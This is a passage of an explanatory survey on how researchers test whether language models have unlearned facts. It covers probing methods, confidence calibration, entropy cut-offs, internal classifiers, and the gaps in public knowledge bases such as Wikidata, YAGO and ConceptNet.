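# Judging what a language model knows from public knowledge bases, and the limits of this for testing unlearning

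## Why does a test of unlearning need a list of what the model knew?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information but keeps the rest of what it learned. Early work mostly made image classifiers forget a whole class of pictures, such as cats or ships. Since about 2022, much of the interest has moved to large language models, which pick up facts, and sometimes whole passages, as they learn to predict the text in huge collections of writing.

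People want to remove some of that material for several reasons. One is privacy. Data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data deleted, and language models can memorise such data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Another reason is copyright, since a model may reproduce passages of a novel. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also mentions hazardous knowledge, since a biology assistant might help someone overcome the bottlenecks in making a biological weapon.

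The most direct remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted text, and Zhang and colleagues take this as their ideal. They divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should forget, and a retain set, which is everything else. By their definition, unlearning succeeds if the changed model behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so most researchers instead train the finished model a little further, using forget-set examples to remove knowledge and, in many methods, retain-set examples to preserve the rest. A test must also check what the model has kept, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything does well on the forget set but is useless otherwise.

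Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, adjusting the model's parameters to make the text in the forget set less probable. Jang and colleagues applied it to language models, and Zhang and colleagues later found that, on its own, it can quickly damage a model so badly that it produces gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation as a fix for gradient ascent. It treats each forget-set example as an answer to avoid and lowers its probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The updates shrink once an example has become improbable, so the model moves away from the original far more slowly than it does under gradient ascent.

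### Facts as triples

To test whether a model knows a fact, researchers need a standard way to write the fact down. They usually write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A knowledge base is an organised collection of triples. One can draw it as a graph, with a dot for each entity (a person, place or thing) and an arrow for each relation. Each arrow on a route through the graph is one hop.

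Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give an example with two hops: (Paris, hosts, Élysée Palace) and then (Élysée Palace, is government seat of, France). Someone who knew only those two facts could reasonably guess that Paris is the capital of France. A chain of facts that supports another fact in this way is called a supporting path. A supporting path doesn't have to prove the fact. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for the Netherlands, where the government sits in The Hague but the capital is Amsterdam.

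Wikidata is by far the largest open knowledge base, with more than 100 million entities and around 1.4 billion facts according to *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023). It is a project of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, and tens of thousands of people contribute to it.

YAGO, which began in 2008 at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, is smaller and stricter because a small team imports facts from larger sources and enforces logical constraints on them. Its third version was limited to Wikipedia and the entities that appear there, according to the survey *Machine Knowledge* (2020). Later versions take their facts from Wikidata.

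ConceptNet grew out of a crowdsourcing project called Open Mind Common Sense. It holds more everyday knowledge about words, such as (dog, has a, tail), than facts about named people and places. The version that Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) present in *ConceptNet 5.5* also draws on the dictionary Wiktionary and on online games that collect common knowledge from their players.

### What the model knew before, and what it can infer afterwards

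Suppose a researcher tests an unlearning method on 100 facts but questions the model only afterwards, and it fails on 70. If the model knew all 100 at the start, the method removed 70 per cent of what it knew. If it knew only 60, then 40 of the failures were there from the beginning, and the method removed 30 facts out of 60, or 50 per cent. A method that did nothing would still have scored 40 per cent. Wei and colleagues criticise many existing evaluations for assuming that the model already knows the facts in the test. Its knowledge of rare entities and specialised relations varies a good deal, so this assumption can make unlearning look more successful than it was.

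Questioning the model both before and after unlearning removes this error, as long as the questions are hard to answer correctly by guessing. The researcher also has to know what to ask about.

Listing what the model knew poses little difficulty when the targets are passages of text. Jang and colleagues took theirs from a pool of 15,000 passages, each 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, that a data-extraction contest had supplied as fairly easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text on average, so they needed to list only the passages themselves. A fact doesn't have fixed boundaries as a passage does, because many different sentences can express it and other facts can imply it.

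*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels, in which Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister. A researcher may train a model until it no longer recalls this. But if the model can still answer that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father, anyone who obtains those two answers can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The triple (Ron, sibling of, Ginny) is the target fact, the one that the model should unlearn, and the two triples about Arthur form a supporting path. Two more triples, about Ron and Ginny's mother, Molly, form another.

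After deep unlearning, the model cannot recall the target fact and nobody can infer it from the facts the model still holds. Superficial unlearning only prevents recall. For the Weasleys, deep unlearning means that the model must lose the sibling triple, at least one triple about Arthur and at least one about Molly. A researcher whose list contained Arthur but not Molly could break the only path on the list and report a success, even though the sibling fact could still be inferred through Molly.

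Deep unlearning is a stricter goal than matching a retrained model, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the ideal. Suppose someone deletes every sentence that calls Ron and Ginny siblings and trains a new model from scratch on the remaining text. The new model meets the retraining standard perfectly, but it fails at deep unlearning because it still learns who their parents are, and the sibling relationship follows from that. The right standard depends on why someone wants the information removed. A publisher who objects to copied pages has little reason to care whether a reader can work out the Weasley family tree, but a woman who wants her home address removed gains nothing if the model still gives her husband's name and his address.

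*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea formally. Let K be the set of facts that the model holds before unlearning, U the facts that the method removes, and R a set of logical rules, such as "if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child". The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if k lies outside the deductive closure of K \ U under R, meaning that k cannot be derived from the remaining facts by applying the rules.

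Wang and colleagues use degrees of confidence instead of strict rules. An inference along a path needs every fact on it, so they rate each path by the model's lowest confidence in any of its facts. Deep unlearning then requires the model's confidence in the target, and the rating of every path the researcher considers, to be at or below a chosen threshold. If the researcher considers no paths, the definition is the same as that of superficial unlearning.

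Each definition starts from a collection of facts that somebody has to provide (K for Wu and colleagues, the set of paths for Wang and colleagues). The same method applied to the same model can pass or fail depending on which facts the collection contains. The collection can't be read off the model because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a language model has no explicit catalogue of entities or relations, and trying every combination would take too much computation. Wikidata's 100 million entities and more than ten thousand relations, for example, allow about 10^20 different triples, and each would need its own question.

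Wei and colleagues therefore chose their candidate facts using a public knowledge base. They call this a practical necessity and concede that it cannot capture everything the model knows. A reference graph is a set of triples, from any source, that a test uses as its list of facts to ask about.

### What is true, what is listed, what the model holds

When a public knowledge base supplies the reference graph, there are three sets of triples: those that are true (for the Weasleys, true in the novels), those that the knowledge base lists, and those that the model holds. The sets partly overlap and form seven regions, excluding false triples that the knowledge base does not list and the model does not hold.

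| Region | True? | Listed? | Held by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listed but unknown facts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlisted knowledge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Facts missing from both | Yes | No | No |
| Shared errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Errors of the knowledge base alone | No | Yes | No |
| Unlisted false beliefs | No | No | Yes |

The regions outside listed knowledge have real examples. Wu and colleagues found cases in which a knowledge base listed country A as a neighbour of country B but did not list B as a neighbour of A. The missing triple is as true as the listed one, and it belongs to unlisted knowledge if a model holds it. As for errors, Suchanek and colleagues counted 47 pairs of Wikidata classes, including "method" and "technique", in which each class was listed as a subclass of the other. At least one of the two triples is wrong unless the two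 classes have exactly the same members.

Some of a model's false beliefs are shared errors, and the rest are unlisted false beliefs. A test of unlearning can't ignore either kind, even though the aim is to remove a true fact, because false premises can lead to a true conclusion. If a model wrongly held that Bill Weasley, Ron and Ginny's eldest brother, was the father of both, those two false triples would support the conclusion that Ron and Ginny are siblings just as well as the true ones about Arthur. Deep unlearning concerns what someone could infer from the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

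The boundary of the model's own set is less sharp than it looks in the table, because it depends on how researchers word their questions and how much confidence they require in the answers. Asking about every triple on a list can separate the facts the model knows from those it doesn't, which is enough to correct the score in the example of the 100 facts. But even perfectly worded questions about listed triples don't by themselves add missing ones. If Molly is absent from the list, no answer about Arthur will add her. The remaining questions are how much unlisted knowledge models hold, how far it distorts the measured success of unlearning, and whether researchers can do better with a graph built from a chosen text, with invented facts, or with a list drawn from the model itself.

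## How do researchers decide whether a fact is present in a model?

Researchers decide whether a model holds a fact by using a probe, which is a question or measurement with a rule for what counts as a pass. The most demanding probes require the model to produce the missing part of a triple. Easier ones let the model choose from a few options, or show it the whole triple and ask whether the triple is correct. A model can fail one probe and pass another on the same fact.

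### Completing a sentence

The approach goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). The researchers drew facts from several collections, including Wikidata and ConceptNet, and turned each into a sentence with a blank. For most relations they wrote a single template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". For the triple (Dante, born in, Florence), the model has to complete "Dante was born in". It passes if it ranks "Florence" above every other word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000.

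The best model tested was BERT-large, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words. It ranked the expected word first for 32.3 per cent of the Wikidata facts, averaged over 41 relations.

A random guess among 21,000 words is almost never right, but a model with no information about a person can often name his language correctly by guessing English. Petroni and colleagues measured the effect of such guessing by scoring a system that always gives the most common answers for a relation, whatever the subject. It scored 22.0 per cent on the Wikidata facts. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", it scored 1.8 per cent and BERT-large scored 74.5, so guessing explains very little of BERT-large's result there. On relations in which a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects, BERT-large did hardly better than the guessing system, with 24.3 per cent against 22.0.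 Researchers later made a harder subset, LAMA-UHN, by filtering out easy-to-answer items, and *CoLAKE* (2020) reports scores on both the original set and the subset.

The low score on relations with several objects is partly a result of how LAMA scores answers, because each question accepts only one object. Asked to complete "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with", BERT-large ranked India first and Uganda second. Kenya has relations with both, but the expected answer was Uganda. To allow for such cases, Petroni and colleagues removed any other object that their data listed as correct before ranking the answers. The model would therefore pass if the data included Kenya's relations with India, but would otherwise fail for giving a true answer. Their Wikidata facts came from a subset of Wikidata, so the correction covered only the relations recorded in that subset.

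The same thing can happen with everyday knowledge. For "Birds have", the expected word was "feathers", but the model's top prediction was "wings". Sometimes the two words differ only in form. The model completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", while the answer in LAMA was "dog", and for an Australian politician's party the model ranked "Labour" above "Labor".

A model's score also depends on how the prompts are worded. Petroni and colleagues found that for some relations another template worked better or worse than theirs, and concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports this, reporting that a more diverse set of prompts significantly raised the scores of BERT models. But the score is a lower bound only if few of the correct answers are lucky, and the 22 per cent from fixed answers makes that doubtful for many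 relations.

Some changes of wording test whether the model responds to the meaning of a sentence at all. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two. The first adds a negation to LAMA's sentences, so that the right completion should change. The second puts a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly without it, as in "Talk? Birds can", followed by a blank. The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates the errors that can result. Petroni and colleagues had themselves warned that BERT might get its answers from words that often occur together in its training text, without "understanding" the sentences.

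### Open questions

LAMA only tested facts with single-token answers, which excludes most personal names. Today's chat models can answer ordinary questions, such as "Where is the Empire State Building located?", at any length. The model passes if its answer is correct. A person or another language model has to grade the answers, because simple string matching would reject many correct ones, such as "NYC" when the listed answer is "New York City".

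Lucky guesses are rare when researchers choose relations whose objects are hard to guess. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses four such relations from Wikidata: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

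A single answer to a question is weak evidence of whether a fact is present in a model, because the answer can change with the question's phrasing and with how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. Even greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer, because that answer may not begin with the most probable first token.

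Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to each question. Averaged over the three models, the greedy answer was right for 21.2 per cent of the questions, and an answer picked at random from the samples was right 13.3 per cent of the time. At least one of all these answers was right for 44.3 per cent of the questions. The pass rate for the same models and questions therefore more than triples from the strictest rule to the most lenient. Some of the extra passes under the lenient rule are probably guesses, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, since a model that names a different record label each time will eventually name the right one.

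The lenient rule still has some merit for testing unlearning, because someone who wants a private address can ask the model a thousand times. But they also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and if the model gives 300 addresses equally often, they have learned little.

### Multiple choice, and Yes or No

With multiple choice, the model only has to recognise the object, not produce it. Wang and colleagues gave each question one correct answer, three plausible wrong ones and a fifth option, "Unknown". A model that knows nothing and never picks "Unknown" will be right a quarter of the time. If it knows 60 facts out of 100 and guesses at the other 40, it will get about ten of those right and seem to know 70. Guessing will also make about a quarter of the facts a model has lost through unlearning still look present.

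The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends partly on the wrong options. "Who is Ron Weasley's father?" is easy if the other three choices are women, and harder if they are Ron's brothers. The order of the options can matter too, since some models choose one letter more often than the others. Wang and colleagues placed the right answer equally often under A, B, C and D, so that a model that always chose A would do no better than chance.

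Researchers can also state the whole triple and ask the model whether it is true. This avoids LAMA's difficulty with several correct objects, because Kenya's relations with India and with Uganda become two separate questions. It also requires the least of the model, which only has to agree.

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, used the simplest version. They turned triples from five knowledge graphs into statements, asked five models to answer True or False, and scored True as 1 and False as 0. A model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. The models didn't do that. On a pharmaceutical graph, for instance, GPT-3.5's most common score for an entity was zero. But the score alone doesn't show how many of the True answers came from knowledge and how many from a tendency to agree.

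False triples can separate the two. If a model says Yes to a share h of the true triples and a share f of the false ones, and if it says Yes to true triples it doesn't know as often as to false ones, then the share it knows is

k = (h − f) / (1 − f).

A model that accepts 80 per cent of the true triples and 30 per cent of the false ones would therefore know roughly 71 per cent of the facts tested. The false triples have to be plausible, or f, the share of them that the model accepts, will be too low. For example, rejecting the claim that Shakespeare is located in *Hamlet* is little evidence of what a model knows.

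Wei and colleagues let models answer Yes, No or Unknown, and chose the wording that gave the best accuracy on 370 true triples and 370 plausible false ones. The Unknown option made the models more cautious and more accurate. This format was less demanding and more reliable than asking models to pick all the reasonable relations between two entities from a list, a task they did badly on, often choosing relations that don't hold.

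### Making the model's confidence mean something

Two models can both answer Yes with very different confidence. One may give Yes a probability of 0.99, while another gives Yes 0.40 and No and Unknown 0.30 each. Wei and colleagues tried asking models how confident they were, as did Gekhman and colleagues, and both groups got poor results. Researchers can instead read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. These may be consistently too high or too low, so researchers calibrate them first. A calibrated confidence of 0.8 means that about 80 per cent of such answers are right.

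The usual method is temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities it computes a raw score z for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Setting T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, so the model looks less confident, and setting it below 1 moves them apart. The order of the options never changes, so the model gives the same answers. Researchers usually fit T on questions with known answers, choosing the value that makes the correct answers most probable overall.

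They then check the result with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. Suppose that 60 answers out of 100 have an average confidence of 0.90 and 80 per cent of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 65 per cent are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

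| Model | Tested by | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Wei and colleagues | 0.475 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wei and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Wang and colleagues | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wang and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.075 |

The Llama model's answers were right much more often than its raw probabilities implied, so scaling changed those probabilities a lot. Anyone who had used the raw numbers would have concluded that the model contained very little knowledge. Scaling made almost no difference for Gemma.

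Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 triples and measured the error on 200 others. Wei and colleagues measured the error on the same 740 triples they had used to choose the wording of their question, so their errors may be somewhat lower than they would be on new triples.

Both teams used equal numbers of true and false triples, but calibration holds only for the mix of questions on which it was fitted. A researcher searching for supporting facts tries many relations between many pairs of entities, and most of those candidates are false. Suppose a Yes with confidence 0.8 is right 80 per cent of the time when half the triples are true. If only one candidate in 20 is true, and the model reacts to true and false ones as before, the same Yes will be right only about 17 per cent of the time.

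### The entropy filter

With calibrated probabilities in hand, researchers still need a cut-off. Both teams use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Wei and colleagues count a triple as known if Yes is the most probable answer and the entropy of the answer probabilities is at most 1 bit. Entropy is zero bits when one option has all the probability. With three options, its maximum is about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

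If a model gives Yes a probability of 0.80, No 0.15 and Unknown 0.05, the three terms of the sum are 0.26, 0.41 and 0.22. H is about 0.88 bits, so the triple passes. If the probabilities are instead 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the terms are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33. H is then about 1.30 bits, so the triple fails, even though Yes is twice as likely as No.

The filter depends on how the probability is split among all three options, not only on the probability of Yes. At an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the probability of Yes can be anywhere from 0.500 to 0.773. It is lowest when Yes and one other option have equal probability and the third has none, and highest when No and Unknown split the remainder evenly. A model that gives 0.55 to Yes, 0.45 to No and 0 to Unknown has an entropy of 0.99 bits and passes, though it is nearly undecided between Yes and No. A model that gives 0.76 to Yes and 0.12 to each of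 the others has 1.04 bits and fails. With the five options that Wang and colleagues use, the range at 1 bit is wider, from 0.500 to 0.829. If the aim is to find facts that the model is likely to assert, a threshold on the probability of the right answer would be easier to interpret.

Calibration also affects which triples count as known. Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.6 for Qwen3.5 27B. That temperature changes raw probabilities of (0.88, 0.09, 0.03) to roughly (0.73, 0.18, 0.09), which raises the entropy from 0.63 to 1.08 bits. The model's answer is Yes both times, but the fact no longer counts as known after scaling.

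Any cut-off also turns gradual changes into sudden ones. A fact whose entropy rises from 0.98 to 1.02 bits during unlearning goes from known to unknown, while one that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 bits remains known, even though the model's uncertainty about it has increased far more.

Unlearning can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Suppose a damaged model puts 99 per cent of its probability on gibberish, 0.90 per cent on Yes, and 0.08 and 0.02 per cent on the other two options. If the researcher rescales the probabilities of just the three options to add up to 1, the model seems to be 90 per cent sure of Yes. Wei and colleagues therefore also required Yes to be the most probable of the model's top five tokens.

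### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

All of these probes judge a model by its outputs or their probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues asked whether a model can hold facts that don't show up in either. They pair correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and define the model's degree of knowledge of a fact, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

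The definition doesn't specify where the scores come from, so Gekhman and colleagues could apply it to both the model's outputs and its inner workings. Two of their three external scores are versions of the probability that the model would generate the answer. For the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of "True". The internal score comes from a small linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes while the model processes a question and an answer. They trained the classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, using about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer.

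One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model about each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

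The classifier did better than every external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, K was 40 per cent higher in relative terms than with the best external score, but the gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. Because the gap varied so much among three models of similar size, the average is a poor guide to what to expect from a fourth.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer from Wikidata to the candidates. For 9 per cent of all questions, the classifier ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in the samples.

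Given how the classifier was trained, it probably didn't just learn to spot what the model would typically say. Its examples of right answers were the model's own greedy answers, and its examples of wrong ones came from more random sampling. If it had learned only that, it would have ranked an answer near the bottom when the model never gives it. But it might have learned something else that often goes with being correct, such as whether the answer names a real record label or a garbled one. Ranking all the candidates for one question doesn't exclude every such shortcut, but it is a stronger test than judging single statements, as Gekhman and colleagues argue, because a model may know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

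Wang and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in larger models. They asked the models for facts about an entity, then decoded the middle layers to find other entities that the answer hadn't mentioned. They asked the model whether and how each decoded entity was related to the first, rather than treating the decoded name itself as a fact. Adding these candidates raised the number of supporting paths that survived checking from 828 to 1,376 for Gemma 4 31B and from 2,218 to 2,618 for Qwen3.5 27B. The method therefore mostly found knowledge that the models leave out of a general answer but state when asked about it directly. This knowledge is less deeply hidden than an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts.

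An internal probe can show that a model still holds information about a fact in some form, even when its answers suggest otherwise. This matters for unlearning because a method may teach a model to stop stating an address without removing the address from the model. A positive probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that someone could extract it just by asking questions. Whether such a result counts as failed unlearning depends on who might attack the model. The risk is greater if the developer publishes the parameters than if the public can only chat with the model, because anyone with the parameters can train a classifier on the hidden states or try to restore the lost behaviour by further training.

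A negative result proves even less, because a different classifier might find what the first one missed. Gekhman and colleagues tried one simple kind and note that the space of possible classifiers is vast. Their method also needs someone to supply the correct answer. The classifier could rank "Volvo Buses" first only because the researchers had included it among the candidates.

### Knowledge or belief?

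Researchers don't agree on what to call what all these probes measure. Petroni and colleagues wrote that a model "knows" a fact if it can complete a sentence stating it. Gekhman and colleagues also speak of knowledge, but complain that the field has no well-defined notion of it, so they offer their ranking definition. Wei and colleagues use both "knowledge" and "belief", and describe the confidence attached to a triple as the model's degree of belief.

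In ordinary use, people can believe what is false but can know only what is true. A researcher testing for knowledge therefore needs to ask only about true triples, and a wrong answer means that the fact is absent. Multiple choice with one correct option works well for such a test, and it makes sense to calibrate confidence against the truth, as both unlearning teams do. Calibration against the truth doesn't measure belief, however, because a model that is firmly and consistently wrong about a triple has a strong belief but poor calibration.

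In Wei and colleagues' test, one model accepted that Mooresville, a town in North Carolina, is in Mecklenburg County, that Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, and that Pineville is in Iredell County. The entropies were 0.47, 0.36 and 0.11 bits, so all three triples passed the filter easily. All three are false, and the second places a county inside a small town, but together they imply the true conclusion that Mooresville is in Iredell County. A human rater cited this chain when scoring the model's supporting facts 4 out of 5 for how well they support that conclusion. A test of knowledge would exclude the chain, but a test of deep unlearning has to include it because false answers count there too.

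It is less clear that the model *believes* that Mecklenburg County is in Pineville. A person who believed this would deny that Pineville is in Mecklenburg County, but the model may answer Yes to both because the two names often appear together. A researcher would have to ask about the reversed triple and try several wordings to find out. Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one wording because testing more would have required more resources. For measuring only what leaks, a single confident Yes may be enough, since the person asking may not check further.

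A test that includes false beliefs also needs false triples, but a knowledge base is meant to list only true ones. Wei and colleagues came across the Pineville triple because they also tried new combinations of the entities and relations in their knowledge base.

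## What do public knowledge bases leave out, and do models know it?

Wei and colleagues combined the entities and relations of a knowledge base in new ways. This can recover a missing link between two listed entities, but not a person, place or relation that the knowledge base lacks. How much this limit matters depends on what public knowledge bases leave out and whether models know it.

### What a missing triple means

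*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes different ways to interpret a missing triple. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing triple is false. This suits a company database, where anyone not listed as an employee doesn't work there. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple may be true or false. Most large public knowledge bases work this way, since nobody expects YAGO to list every American citizen.

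Both assumptions cause problems when answering questions. Suppose a knowledge base lists Marie Curie only as a Polish citizen. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to whether she was also an Australian citizen is no, which is right, but the answer for French citizenship is also no, which is wrong. Under the open-world assumption, the answer to both questions is "unknown", and a strictly open-world system can never answer no.

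The partial-completeness assumption lies between the two. It holds that if a knowledge base lists at least one object for a subject and a relation, it lists them all. If it lists none, nothing follows. One listed birthplace therefore rules out any other. The assumption fails for Curie's citizenship, because one listed country would wrongly rule out the other two. It still worked very well for birthplace, gender and nationality in tests on YAGO and Wikidata. Marriage was much harder, and even several signals combined couldn't reliably show whether a person had more spouses than the knowledge base listed.

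Coverage, which Razniewski and colleagues call recall, measures how much is there:

coverage = true triples that the knowledge base lists / all true triples.

Coverage is the share of the true answers to a particular question that a knowledge base lists. If Curie won 37 awards and a knowledge base lists two, its coverage of her awards is 5.4 per cent, but its coverage of her birthplace may be 100 per cent, so a single figure for the whole knowledge base would mean little. For some relations, the total number of true answers is undefined. Einstein's hobbies included the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count.

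An unlearning test that is passed once the model has lost every listed path relies on the closed-world assumption that no other paths exist. It relies on this assumption even if the list comes from a knowledge base whose creators never claimed it was complete.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a missing link between two entities that the knowledge base already has. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) looked for such gaps in Wikidata across 16 relations. They found 46.9 million cases where a suitable subject had no object at all, compared with 38.7 million existing statements. The gaps included 7.9 million people with no recorded native language. The count excludes subjects that have only some of their objects, so the true number of missing links is higher.

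Public knowledge bases are especially incomplete on family ties. Razniewski and colleagues report on a program that used handwritten patterns to extract the number of children a person had from text. It found a number for about 86,200 people in Wikidata, but Wikidata listed all the children of only 2.65 per cent of them. A chain from Ron Weasley through his father to Ginny depends on such parent-child triples.

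Some of those children probably have no entry of their own, which is the second kind of gap, a missing entity. Wikidata's volunteers accept only entries that meet the community's criteria for notability, so most private individuals are absent. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, compared eight classes of entities in Wikidata with outside counts:

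| Class | Outside count | In Wikidata, 2018 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities of the Czech Republic | 6,258 | 6,256 | over 99.9% |
| Paintings by Vincent van Gogh | 864 | 848 | 98% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,669 | 4,222 | 90% |
| Volcanoes | 1,500 | 1,273 | 85% |
| Hospitals | 12,090 | 10,215 | 84% |
| Video game consoles | 184 | 144 | 78% |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 93 | 63 | 68% |
| Mountains | 1,000,809 | 444,222 | 44% |

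Official lists of municipalities exist and are easy to import, but no such list defines what counts as a mountain, and Luggen and colleagues call their reference figure for mountains only suggestive. The ratios can also overstate Wikidata's coverage. The figure of 1,500 volcanoes comes from a page about active ones, so any extinct volcanoes among the 1,273 in Wikidata make the ratio too high. Wikidata has also roughly doubled in size since then, so some of these gaps will have closed.

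The third kind of gap is a missing relation type. If a knowledge base has no relation for hobbies, it cannot record that Einstein played the violin for pleasure, even if its entries are otherwise complete. Razniewski and colleagues cite a comparison which found that popular knowledge bases had between 13 and 126 of the 163 relations that appear in a few Wikipedia articles.

Lastly, some facts don't fit into a triple. Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize, which is a notable fact about his career, but an ordinary triple can express only that a relation holds. Conditions ("she inherits the house if she marries") and statements about unnamed things ("he owned several boats") are also hard to express as triples. Someone could still use such facts to infer others.

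Researchers ran a program that extracts simple statements from the whole of English Wikipedia, then looked for them in DBpedia, a knowledge base built largely from Wikipedia's own information boxes. DBpedia fully contained 18 per cent of the statements, partly contained 23 per cent and lacked the remaining 59 per cent. The missing statements included the 42 per cent of all statements that DBpedia's relations and format couldn't express. The third and fourth kinds of gap therefore account for about 70 per cent of the missing statements, and more diligent data entry would not have added these.

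Coverage of everyday knowledge is even lower. Five knowledge bases, including ConceptNet, contained between 0.1 and 23.2 per cent of the statements that a program had extracted from elementary science texts. Knowledge bases typically contain between 5 and 13 per cent of what people spontaneously say about a concept such as "lion".

### Estimating how many entities are missing

For most classes, no outside count exists, but statisticians can still estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count fish. A biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and lets them go. If 40 per cent of the next day's catch is marked, the seven marked fish are probably about 40 per cent of the population, so the pond holds roughly 17 fish.

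Luggen and colleagues treat each edit to Wikidata as a catch. They divide the edit history into 30-day periods and record which members of a class, such as museums, appear in at least one edit in each period. A museum counts as one observation per period, however many edits it appears in. They then need three numbers: D, the number of different museums seen so far; n, the total number of observations; and f₁, the number of museums seen in only one period.

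Imagine removing one observation at random. The museum in it would be new to the remaining data only if this had been its sole observation, and the chance of that is f₁/n. So f₁/n is also roughly the chance that the next observation will be a museum nobody has seen yet. This reasoning goes back to the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If every museum is equally likely to turn up, f₁/n is the share of museums still missing, and the estimated total is

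N = D / (1 − f₁/n).

Suppose editors have touched 80 museums, with 200 observations in all, and 40 of the museums appeared in only one period. Then f₁/n is 0.2, and the estimate is 80 / 0.8, or 100 museums, of which 20 are missing.

The method assumes that the class does not grow or shrink in reality, that observations are independent, and that each museum's chance of appearing stays the same over time. The formula above also assumes that this chance is equal for all museums. In practice, obscure museums attract fewer edits, which makes the estimate too low. If a volunteer imports 500 museums at once, f₁ jumps and the estimate becomes too high.

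Luggen and colleagues therefore tried several variants, and recommend two for incomplete classes. One caps f₁ so that bulk imports distort the estimate less. The other adds nearly all the museums seen only once to the current count: N = D + f₁(k − 1)/k, where k is the number of periods. With 24 periods, the estimated total in the example is about 118 instead of 100, so switching to this formula nearly doubles the estimated number of missing museums.

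According to Razniewski and colleagues, the estimates converged on the true figure for five of the eight classes. They helped least where the most entities were missing, as with mountains. There, the plain count of listed entries was off by about 752,000 on average (with later months weighted more heavily), and the best estimator was still off by about 644,000. No variant of the method can detect entities that nobody would ever add, such as people who fail the notability test. The method also counts only entities, not the links that make up a supporting path.

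### The further selection behind YAGO3-10

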